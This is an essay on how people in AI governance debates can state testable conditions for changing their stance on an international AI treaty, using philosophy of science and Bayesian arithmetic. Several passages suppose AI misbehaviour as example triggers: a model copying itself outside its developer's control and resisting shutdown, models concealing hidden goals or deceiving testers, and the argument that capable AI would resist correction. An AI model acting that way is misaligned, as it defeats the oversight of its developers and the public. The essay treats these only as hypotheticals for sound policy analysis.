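# What makes a good mind-change condition on AI governance: standards and tests

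## What a mind-change condition is, and what falsifiability asks of it

A mind-change condition is a statement, made in advance, of what would lead a person or organization to reverse a stance. In AI governance, the field that studies how states, companies and international bodies should control artificial intelligence, the stance is often a view on a treaty. Supporters of strict international limits want states to agree, for example, to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. They disagree about what to ban and for how long. Some skeptics oppose such limits because they doubt the danger. Others accept the danger but doubt that a treaty would work, or fear the powers that enforcement would require. Much of the dispute is about events that have not happened yet. If people state beforehand what would change their minds,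 others can check later whether they followed the evidence.

A skeptic who says, "I would support a treaty if AI became dangerous," has committed herself to almost nothing. A supporter of the treaty can point to harm that AI has already done and claim that the condition is met, and she can answer that she meant something worse. A stronger word would not help much. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether these are different things. It proposes reserving "existential risk" for human extinction. That definition is clear but useless as a trigger, because nobody would be alive to change their mind. Even with an agreed meaning for "dangerous", the skeptic has not said who decides whether the condition is met, by when, or whether her "support"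 means a signature, a vote or money.

A full condition has a trigger, a resolution source, a date and a stated response. The trigger is the event or measurement that the condition names. The resolution source is the person, body or dataset used to settle whether the trigger has occurred. The table gives two complete examples, both invented.

| Part | A skeptic's condition | A supporter's condition |
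|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there for seven days despite attempts to shut it down | Auditors who do not know what to look for find the hidden goal in at least 19 of 20 models that other researchers have trained to conceal one |
| Resolution source | A published finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models | A panel of five named academics who take no money from AI companies |
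| Date | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2029 |
| Stated response | Publicly endorse a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI models | Withdraw support for an international halt and back national licensing instead |

People tend to forget the date. Without one, the author can always say that the trigger has not occurred yet, and so never has to admit that the evidence went the other way. The stated response matters because a person can concede a point about AI and still oppose the treaty.

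### The components of a stance

That last possibility need not be dishonest. A stance on a treaty combines several claims, and people can hold the same stance for different reasons. Some of the claims are factual ones about AI, such as that companies will build systems they cannot control. Others are about whether a treaty would work, such as whether inspectors could find a hidden data center or whether the major powers would comply. Others are about the dangers of the treaty itself, which might concentrate power in an enforcement body or delay useful medicine. The stance also depends on values, including how much risk a person is willing to accept.

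The skeptic in the table has chosen a trigger about AI. If she objects mainly because she fears a global enforcement body, a runaway model may alarm her without changing her mind, and she will have named the wrong condition in good faith. She needs to find her crux, the question whose answer would change her view on the larger question.

Swoboda and colleagues apply this kind of separation to an argument that skeptics often use, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. They break the argument into premises and examine each one. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. They accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could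 also pay for work on present harms. New evidence on any of these points could change the verdict, and separating the premises makes those points easier to see.

Evidence can bear on claims about AI, about whether a treaty would work and about its dangers, but it cannot settle how much risk a person ought to accept. Risk tolerance sets how much evidence is enough. Suppose two ministers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and agree on how the treaty would work. One wants a halt whenever the chance exceeds 1 percent, the other only above 20 percent. These are their decision thresholds, the probabilities at which their preferred policies switch. If a report contains evidence that raises both ministers' estimates to 10 percent, both have learned something, but neither changes policy.

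Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that the more severe and irreversible a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence of safety should be. Navaie compares this to commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but applies only the principle to AI, not the number, because AI has no comparable accident record. Supporters and skeptics of a world enforcement body can both use this principle because they disagree about which loss would be permanent. A skeptic might believe, for example, that states could never dismantle such a body once they had built it.

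### What Popper asked for

The demand that people say in advance what would count against their views comes mainly from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) traces it to Vienna in 1919, where he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

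Popper was troubled by how easily Adler's theory fitted everything. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. In Adler's terms, the first man needed to prove that he dared commit a crime, and the second needed to prove that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behavior that the theory couldn't explain in this way, which its admirers considered its great strength.

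Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun appear to shift slightly away from it. Astronomers can see those stars only during an eclipse, so they photograph them then, photograph the same stars at night, and compare their positions. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If the shift had been definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain outcomes, and that a confirmation counts only when the prediction was risky. His most relevant point for mind-change conditions is in a footnote, where he says that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

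*A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives a smaller example. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not an empirical statement, because no weather could refute it, whereas "It will rain here tomorrow" is one. This test relies on an asymmetry between proof and disproof. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. In general, a theory is false if an observation it implies fails to occur, but the observation doesn't prove the theory if it does occur.

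Some reasoning about AI resembles Adler's, in that every result supports the same conclusion. A model that misbehaves in a safety test counts as dangerous, and one that passes may be hiding its behavior from the testers, so that, as Navaie writes, the pass may itself be evidence of deception. Navaie does not argue that way. The paper uses Popper against the developers, treating "this system is safe" as the conjecture that has to survive severe tests. The worry about deception is reasonable, but a treaty supporter who borrows it still has to say which result would count as evidence of safety.

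On the skeptical side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI changes society through slow adoption, which leaves people many chances to steer it. They write that neither disappointment with GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in 2025, nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about this thesis. They also grant that many readers find it almost tautological. That brings it close to a claim no outcome could refute, such as "it will rain or it will not." Yet they also make predictions that could be proved wrong, for instance that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. As a mind-change condition, that prediction still lacks a date, a judge and a statement of which policy they would adopt if it failed.

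An unfalsifiable claim can still have value. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths nobody could test. Critics such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen call fears of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable. If they are right, the evidence does not yet support those fears, but the fears may still be correct.

### Where the blame for a failed prediction goes

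Popper's picture assumes that when a prediction fails, everyone can tell which claim was wrong. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, had already explained why physicists often cannot. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several assumptions about how matter acts on them, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. His experiment showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but not whether it was the projectiles or one of the other assumptions. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess which organ is diseased from the symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

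The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all human knowledge. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) claims that anyone can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, if necessary by pleading hallucination. Philosophers call the combined difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem, though Duhem claimed less than Quine did. Joy's *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (1979) argues that Duhem's thesis does not imply that a determined defender can always rescue a hypothesis. Quine also allowed that people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks down it and finds none, will give up that belief and leave physics alone. Anyone writing a mind-change condition should therefore choose a trigger with few assumptions between the observation and the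 claim at stake.

Predictions about AI usually depend on many other assumptions, and a failed prediction can be blamed on any of them. Suppose a supporter predicts that once models reach a certain score on a test of planning, one of them will try to escape its developer's control within a year. If models reach the score and no attempt is reported that year, she can say that the test did not measure planning, that the safeguards worked, or that the company kept an attempt secret. Or suppose an AI system beats a panel of forecasters over a year of election questions. A skeptic can say that the panel lacked training, that its members worked alone, or that they had no software to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows all three replies, because it is about trained people, particularly in teams and especially with simple automated tools. They were right to put these qualifications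 in writing before any contest, but until someone specifies which panel counts, a skeptic can always blame a defeat on the choice of panel.

Such replies are not always evasions. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973), a philosopher who admired Popper but disagreed with him, points out that good scientists routinely behave this way. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps Newton's laws and checks whether the atmosphere has distorted the observation. He may even propose an unseen planet and calculate where it must be. Lakatos called the laws a scientist refuses to give up the hard core of a research programme, and the assumptions he is willing to adjust its protective belt. He thought it interesting to ask a Marxist what event would make him abandon Marxism, but added that the same question about Newton would have left some Newtonians just as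 nonplussed. So a person who cannot name a mind-change condition on the spot is not necessarily a dogmatist.

Lakatos located the difference in what the adjustments produce. In a progressive programme, they lead to new and surprising predictions that come true, as when Halley's comet returned on schedule 72 years after Halley calculated that it would. In a degenerating programme, they only explain failures after the event. For example, Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society, and they came up with an explanation after it happened in backward Russia instead.

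Both camps in the treaty debate have a core and a belt. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly identify their core as the causal account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact AI might have. In a footnote, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. They do not regard this as a refutation, because they think even self-improving AI would run into obstacles outside the technology. The footnote is still the closest the essay comes to a mind-change condition, and the phrase "more likely" suggests that such conditions can realistically make a thesis less probable without refuting it.

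On the other side, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind fears of rogue AI. The argument is that people cannot specify exactly what they want from a machine, and that a machine with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. A sufficiently capable machine would therefore resist correction and win. Most of the rest belongs to the protective belt. A supporter can move the expected date by ten years, or replace a sudden leap in capability with a gradual climb, without giving up any part of that argument. These changes may be justified. But if she makes them every time a forecast fails and never predicts anything new, Lakatos's complaint about the Marxists applies to her too.

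### What survives for a stance

A stance cannot be falsified in the way that "all swans are white" can, because it is a view about what states should do, and no observation directly contradicts a "should". The factual claims beneath it are also hard to test. "No AI system will ever cause a catastrophe" is a universal claim that a single case would refute, but that case would be the catastrophe itself. "Some AI system will one day cause a catastrophe" is an existential claim, which no number of quiet years can refute. Careful people in both camps speak of probabilities instead, but these escape refutation too. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos observed of the strictest version of falsificationism that no finite sample can disprove a universal probabilistic theory. A person's estimate that catastrophe has a 10 percent chance is even harder to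 test, because there is only one world to observe and either outcome is compatible with the estimate.

Refutation is therefore too much to ask, but people can ask for evidence that counts against the stance, meaning evidence that is more likely if the stance is mistaken than if it is sound (statisticians express how much more likely as a likelihood ratio). Popper's requirement that the author name the observations before anyone has made them still applies.

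Popper conceded that a defender can always escape refutation by adding an assumption, changing a definition or refusing to accept the result, so he made it a rule of method that scientists do not do these things. Someone who states a mind-change condition can likewise list the excuses they agree not to use. The skeptic in the table might promise not to object afterwards that the model was following a badly worded instruction, or that the developer has since fixed the fault. The supporter might promise not to argue that the models whose goals the auditors uncovered were simpler than future ones will be.

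A blanket ban on excuses would go too far, because excuses are sometimes true. The unseen planet may be there. Under a ban, the author would have to reverse her stance even if the test was faulty, and no sensible person should agree to that. Lakatos's distinction suggests letting her keep an excuse in reserve if she says in advance what else would have to be observable for it to hold. For example, a supporter who reserves the right to call a clean result deception could specify that the model must then behave differently when it has no sign that anyone is testing it, and name who will check. Lakatos would have given a struggling programme decades to recover, but governments deciding on a treaty may not have that long.

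A condition can meet all of these demands and still be poor, for instance because its trigger would come too late to act on. A good condition meets four standards. It is specific enough that people who disagree about the treaty would still agree on what counts as the trigger. People with no stake in the result can observe whether it is met. It is settled before an irreversible outcome, whether that would come from AI or from the institutions built to govern it. It applies the same rules of evidence to supporters and skeptics.

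The four standards are proposals of the same kind as Popper's own criterion. He called it a proposal for a convention, admitted that value judgments had guided him to it, and asked readers to judge it by its consequences. No body has adopted the four standards as a set, and they do not follow from Popper by logic alone, so each needs its own argument and its own test against conditions that people have published.

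## How strong the evidence must be to reverse a stance

Evidence can count against a stance and still be too weak to reverse it, as it was for the two ministers. To name a trigger that would change her mind, a person has to work out how far it would move her estimate and how far the estimate must move before she would prefer a different policy. She can calculate how far the estimate would move with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Whether she would then prefer a different policy also depends on the treaty's benefits and drawbacks.

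The rule is simplest in odds. A 25 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 3, one chance of catastrophe for every three chances of none. Updating then takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a warning sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, so the ratio is 3. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent, moves to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Someone who started at 1 to 99, or 1 percent, moves to 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. They agree on how strong the evidence is, so the gap that remains between them after the sign appears does not show that either has ignored it.

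Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant, however dramatic it looks. For instance, both camps expect AI models to keep reaching top scores on standard tests, so one more top score has a ratio near 1.

### When the trigger does not occur

If a trigger would raise someone's estimate, its absence has to lower it. This principle goes by the name of conservation of expected evidence, and it follows from the rules of probability:

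present estimate = (chance of the trigger × estimate if it occurs) + (chance of no trigger × estimate if it does not)

A person who expected to be more worried whichever way things went would already have reason to be more worried today.

The principle rules out treating every safety test result as bad news. A supporter may believe that misbehavior shows danger and that a clean result is only weak evidence of safety, but she cannot believe that both results should raise her estimate of the risk. If a clean result would raise it, misbehavior would have to lower it. Suppose she puts the risk at 25 percent, gives the model a 30 percent chance of misbehaving, and would raise her estimate to 32 percent if it did. Then a clean result must lower her estimate to 22 percent.

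The same arithmetic applies to skeptics. Someone who would be alarmed by a runaway model should become slightly calmer with each year that passes without one. If they always thought such an event was unlikely, a quiet year is only weak evidence of safety, because they already expected it.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute report, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had forecasters who disagree about AI search for cruxes that would settle by 2030. The report gives two illustrative cases, each with a different crux, to show how much a person's best crux might move them. One forecaster, here called Nora, is concerned about AI, and her crux would reassure her. The other, here called Sam, is skeptical, and his crux would alarm him.

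| | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux occurs | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it occurs | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Likelihood ratio if it occurs | about 0.2 | about 3.5 |
| Average of the two estimates | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0 | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0 |

Nora's ratio is the change in her odds of catastrophe, which go from 1:3 to about 1:15, so the evidence divides them by five. Equivalently, she thinks her crux has a 5 percent chance of occurring if catastrophe is coming and a 25 percent chance if it isn't. Sam gives his crux a 67 percent chance if catastrophe is coming and just under 20 percent otherwise.

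Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for their estimate if a crux occurred, then calculated the estimate if it did not occur so that the averages would balance. The balance is therefore no evidence that real forecasters are consistent. A person who writes down all four numbers may well find them inconsistent. Suppose a skeptic's estimate is 1 percent, but she gives a runaway model by 2028 a 50 percent chance and says it would raise her estimate to 10 percent. Those last two numbers imply a current estimate of at least 5 percent, so either she thinks the runaway model is less likely than she claims or she is more worried than she claims.

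Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent cannot assign more than a 10 percent chance to seeing evidence that would raise it above 1 percent. People with very low estimates should expect most triggers to leave their estimates roughly unchanged.

### From an estimate to a stance

Nora's estimate falls by three quarters and Sam's more than triples, but each would change their mind about a treaty only if their new estimate crossed their decision threshold.

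On a simple account, a treaty is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm and expense it brings. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a treaty, r the share of that probability the treaty removes, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let C be the treaty's ordinary cost, such as slower growth or delayed medicine. The treaty might also do serious damage of its own, for instance through an enforcement body that abuses its powers. Let q be the probability of that and H the size of the damage, so that q × H is the expected harm. A person should support the treaty if

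p × r × L > C + q × H

and dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold:

p* = (C + q × H) / (r × L)

The values and units in this example are invented: L = 100, r = 0.3, C = 1, q = 0.05 and H = 40. The treaty's cost and expected harm total 1 + (0.05 × 40) = 3. It removes 30 percent of a loss of 100, which is worth 30 if catastrophe is certain and proportionally less if it isn't. The threshold probability of catastrophe is therefore 3 / 30, or 10 percent.

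Nora supports the treaty at an estimate of 25 percent because she expects a benefit of 7.5, which outweighs the downside of 3. If her crux occurs, her estimate falls to 6.2 percent and the expected benefit to about 1.9, so she opposes the treaty. Sam opposes it at 1 percent. If his crux occurs, his estimate rises to 3.37 percent, but he still opposes the treaty because the expected benefit is only about 1, even though he has taken the evidence as seriously as Nora has.

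The 10 percent threshold also determines how strong a trigger must be to reverse a stance. To get from 25 percent to below 10, Nora needs a trigger with a likelihood ratio under one third, and hers has a ratio of 0.2. To get from 1 percent to above 10, Sam needs a ratio of more than 11. A person who starts at 0.1 percent needs a ratio of more than 111. If two triggers as strong as Sam's were independent, together they would take him to just under 11 percent, enough to reverse his stance. In practice they might not be independent. If an AI system that seeks power is also likely to resist shutdown, seeing it do both is weaker evidence than two unrelated discoveries. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would respond to several cruxes at once, so we cannot tell from their report how many it would take to reverse a stance.

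A threshold can also be much lower than 10 percent. One participant in the skeptical group wrote that the policy response to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25 percent chance, because both are "too damn high". This participant's threshold is therefore below 1 percent. In Rosenberg and colleagues' report, "skeptic" means someone with a low estimate of the danger and doesn't imply a stance on any treaty.

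The left side of the inequality uses the standard identity that expected loss equals the probability of an event times the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out this identity and cautions that it does not assign an agreed value to humanity's future. People have to choose L and H partly according to their values. The paper also warns that a single probability can mislead when the period and the outcome are unclear. Nora's 25 percent covers the years to 2100 and counts only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. If she also wants a treaty to prevent lesser disasters, she needs a higher p or a separate term for them.

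Her figure is also an imprecise stand-in for p. It forecasts what will happen, including whatever governments do, whereas p is the risk without a treaty. The difference can be large. Three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project because of how governments and the public were responding to AI.

### Conditions about the treaty itself

Much of the debate about mind-change conditions concerns p, the danger from AI. Evidence can also change the other inputs to the inequality, and a condition may be about any of them. Using the same invented numbers, the table shows how much each input alone would have to change to reverse the stance of a supporter at 25 percent and an opponent at 5 percent.

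| Input | The supporter at 25% reverses if it | The opponent at 5% reverses if it |
|---|---|---|
| p, probability of catastrophe | falls below 10% | rises above 10% |
| r, share of the risk removed | falls below 0.12 | rises above 0.6 |
| q, probability of serious harm from the treaty | rises above about 16% | falls below 1.25% |
| C, ordinary cost | rises above 5.5 | cannot fall far enough |

The opponent could therefore name a trigger unrelated to how dangerous AI is. She might agree to support the treaty if inspectors in a trial found most of the data centers that a cooperating government had hidden, which would bear on r. Or she might ask for a clause that dissolves the enforcement body unless its members renew it every five years, which would bear on q. Lower costs alone would not persuade her, because the harm she expects from the treaty already exceeds the benefit she sees in it.

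Sam puts the risk at 1 percent, so fewer changes could reverse his stance. He would oppose even a treaty that removed all of the risk, because removing a 1 percent chance of losing 100 is worth 1 and the treaty means giving up 3. If he says that working inspections alone would change his mind, he has misjudged his own position. Someone with a very low estimate has to name either a single trigger about AI or several changes to the treaty together.

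One event can also change two inputs at once. Suppose a runaway model leads the 5 percent opponent to raise her estimate to 15 percent, which is above the threshold. But the model was running on ordinary office computers, which a cap on large data centers would not cover, so she also halves her estimate of r to 0.15. The threshold then doubles to 20 percent, and she still opposes the treaty. A supporter may accuse her of going back on her word, but her position is consistent with her estimates. She could have avoided the dispute by stating her assumption about r in advance.

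A forecast conditional on a policy combines what the policy does with what its adoption reveals. Because r covers only what the policy does, it would be a mistake to read r off people's forecasts. The median concerned participant gave a 9 percent chance of catastrophe if states had enforced an international halt of at least six months by 2030, and about 22 percent if they had not. Some of that drop could come from other kinds of cooperation, since states that could enforce a halt would probably be cooperating well in other ways too. Adoption can also raise a forecast. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a set of regulations might make people safer, but news that Congress had passed them could raise a forecaster's estimate because it would suggest that something alarming had happened first.

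### Likely triggers and decisive ones

Nora and Sam both give their cruxes a 20 percent chance. Other triggers either are much more likely but would move them less, or would move them a great deal but will almost certainly not occur. Rosenberg and colleagues compare cruxes by their value of information, which they define as how much learning the answer to a crux is expected to improve a forecaster's score on the main question. They use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better.

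The calculation has two steps. If b is the estimate before and a the estimate after, the expected gain in score from moving is

D = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b))

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average of the two possible gains, weighted by their chances:

value of information = (chance of the crux × D if it occurs) + (chance of no crux × D if it does not)

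Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms so that proportional changes count, because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. They also express each result as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Nora's crux is worth about 5 percent of her maximum, and Sam's is worth between 9 and 10 percent of his. In absolute terms, Nora's is worth more than five times as much as Sam's, because she is at 25 percent and has more uncertainty to resolve than Sam, who is at 1 percent.

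The measure can rank triggers in the wrong order for mind-change conditions. Consider two invented triggers for Sam. The mild one has an even chance of occurring, and would move him from 1 percent to 1.5 percent if it occurred and to 0.5 percent if it didn't. The decisive one has one chance in a thousand of occurring and would move him to 20 percent. The mild trigger is worth 2.4 percent of his maximum and the decisive one 0.8 percent, so the mild trigger scores three times as high. Yet only the decisive trigger could reverse his stance, because his threshold is 10 percent.

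Decision theorists define "value of information" differently, as the expected gain from being able to choose a policy after learning the answer. By that measure, the mild trigger is worth nothing to Sam, since he would oppose the treaty either way. The decisive trigger is worth only 0.003. At 20 percent, the treaty's benefit is 6 and its price is 3, so he would gain 3 by switching, but the chance of that is one in a thousand.

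Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find the questions from which people would learn the most on average, and their measure is right for that purpose. They separately list "red flags", events that would greatly alarm a group if they occurred, however unlikely the group considers them. One red flag is two AI disasters within three years, the second deadlier than the first. This would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, but it ranks low on value of information because skeptics consider it very unlikely.

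A mind-change condition needs a trigger strong enough to move its author across the threshold, which favors red flags. But an author risks very little by naming a red flag. If Sam names his one-in-a-thousand trigger and the date passes without it, his estimate falls only from 1 percent to 0.98 percent. Popper's complaint about predictions that were never risky applies here. Mild triggers can add up, but Sam would need about six independent ones like the one above, and all of them would have to occur. His best option may be to combine a trigger such as his original crux with a second one of similar strength.

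An author can guard against both faults by publishing how likely she thinks the trigger is, along with her estimates before and after it. Readers can then check that the numbers are consistent, that the trigger would move her estimate past her threshold, and that it has a real chance of occurring.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All of this assumes that people can sensibly estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a skeptic. Insurers can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the system is purely physical, but nobody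 has a comparable model of AI and the institutions around it. That leaves only the forecaster's judgment. In a 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was a 12 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor put this at no less than a hundred times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions.

They argue that a good track record would not help, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never goes below 1 percent. With the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better than the second.

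Averaging many opinions does not solve this if the people or machines giving them share a bias. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave 241 language models a survey question that AI researchers had already answered with estimates from 0 to 100 percent. The models' median was 10 percent, and nine tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence if, as seems likely, the models learned from much of the same writing.

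*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that people can't assign probabilities unless they can list the distinct things that might happen. Those who assess a new medicine often can, because they know roughly what might go wrong, but nobody has such a list for the most advanced AI. A person's mind-change conditions may therefore omit the event that ought to change her mind, because she never thought of it.

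The problems that Narayanan and Kapoor describe all apply to one part of the likelihood ratio, the chance of the trigger if catastrophe is coming. The other part is the chance of the trigger if no catastrophe is coming. For someone with a low estimate, this is almost the same as the trigger's overall chance (19.5 and 20 percent in Sam's case), which is an ordinary forecast about the next few years. Others can score him on it along with many similar forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that little evidence could move anyone's estimate much, so forecasts mostly reflect what people believed when they started. If so, honest likelihood ratios are close to 1, and someone at 1 percent with a threshold of 10 percent will rarely find a strong enough trigger.

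Their main concern, though, is with governments. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers it cannot justify to those people, but they don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. A mind-change condition commits only its author, who can use a number to keep herself consistent without claiming that it justifies government action. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists often read such numbers modestly, as statements about what an assessor believes given what she knows.

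The objection also counts against skeptics, because someone who doesn't know p can't know that it is below the threshold. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander agreed that the forecasts are unreliable and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. He did not conclude that governments should restrict AI.

### The ignorance behind a number

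Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that the usual numbers are poor and proposes adding to them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die with only three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so the evidence in favor is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are certain to be blank, so as many as four could have stars. He calls that 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

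For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (Belief), certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25 percent might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], where she knows everything relevant and the rest is chance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where she knows next to nothing. Lohn shows that a skeptic at 0.1 percent and a concerned person at 25 percent could have the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

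How strong a trigger has to be depends on how much evidence the expert already has. Suppose both versions of the 25 percent expert read a new, independent safety study that justifies 10 percent certainty that there will be no catastrophe and leaves the other 90 percent open. Lohn describes two rules for combining independent evidence, and here they lead to the same probabilities. The well-informed expert goes from 25 percent to 23, while the ignorant one drops to less than 1 because the study outweighs the little evidence she had. With a threshold of 10 percent, only the ignorant expert changes her stance. Anyone who saw only their identical starting figures would mistake this difference for stubbornness or fickleness.

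The size of that swing depends on how Lohn turns three numbers into a probability. Someone who divided the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would have put the ignorant expert near 50 percent initially. Lohn concedes that different rules for combining evidence can produce strange and conflicting results, and that policymakers should trust experts' statements about the strength of evidence no more than their probabilities. His practical advice does not depend on the mathematics. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. An author who answers those questions in her condition gives readers some idea of how easily she should change her mind.

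### Stating a condition with ranges

A person who distrusts single numbers can give a range instead. Mathematicians call this an imprecise probability, and *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes it as a pair of lower and upper values. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe between 0.2 and 4 percent and keeps the invented threshold of 10 percent. She names a trigger and judges its likelihood ratio to be between 3 and 10. If the trigger occurs, her new range runs from 0.6 to 29 percent. The threshold falls within that range, so she cannot tell from it whether to change her stance.

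She also needs a rule for which end of her range must pass 10 percent before she supports the treaty. If it is the top, now at 4 percent, a ratio of 2.7 is enough. If it is the bottom, she needs a ratio of 55. Evidence cannot determine which rule she should use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes a similar point about regulators, who can use the upper bound of a risk to err on the side of caution or the lower bound to avoid unnecessary rules. Without a rule, she could decide after the event which end she meant, which a mind-change condition is supposed to prevent.

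Ranges work better for the inputs that describe the treaty. Nora's reversal assumed that the treaty removes 30 percent of the risk, a figure with no evidence behind it. But if r is the share of the risk that the treaty removes, she supports the treaty when she puts the risk at 25 percent and opposes it at 6.2 percent for any r between 0.12 and 0.48. She only needs to be confident that r lies in that range, and she can say so in her condition. A skeptic can test a trigger in the same way, by checking whether her stance would reverse across all the values she considers reasonable. If it would, the exact values hardly matter.

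The method fails for someone who claims to know nothing. Evidence short of proof cannot narrow a range from 0 to 100 percent, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, and a probability of 100 percent is just as fixed. *Possibilistic inferential models* calls it completely unrealistic to expect data to turn total ignorance into an answer that is both precise and reliable. A person who says that nobody can know anything about the risk therefore cannot offer a condition about it. She can still offer one about r, q or C, provided she first says what she thinks states should do while p is unknown.

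## Whether the trigger is specific enough to settle

People have to agree that a trigger has occurred before they can update on it or hold its author to it. Decision analysts check for this with the clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who knows every fact about the past, present and future but has no judgment of her own. A trigger passes if she could say whether it occurred without asking what the author meant.

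*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives "price of wheat in 1980" as an example of a phrase that is too vague. A clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, which kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. In the manual's improved version, the question is what 10,000 bushels cost at the Chicago Commodity Exchange when trading closes on June 30, 1980, which still doesn't specify the kind of wheat.

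The skeptic's trigger in the first section, a copied model that runs for seven days despite attempts to shut it down, is not specific enough for the clairvoyant to settle every case. It is unclear whether the seven days start again if the copy moves to a new computer every few hours. And if nobody notices the copy for a month, nobody attempts to shut it down, so the trigger as written has not occurred, even though most people would find that case more alarming.

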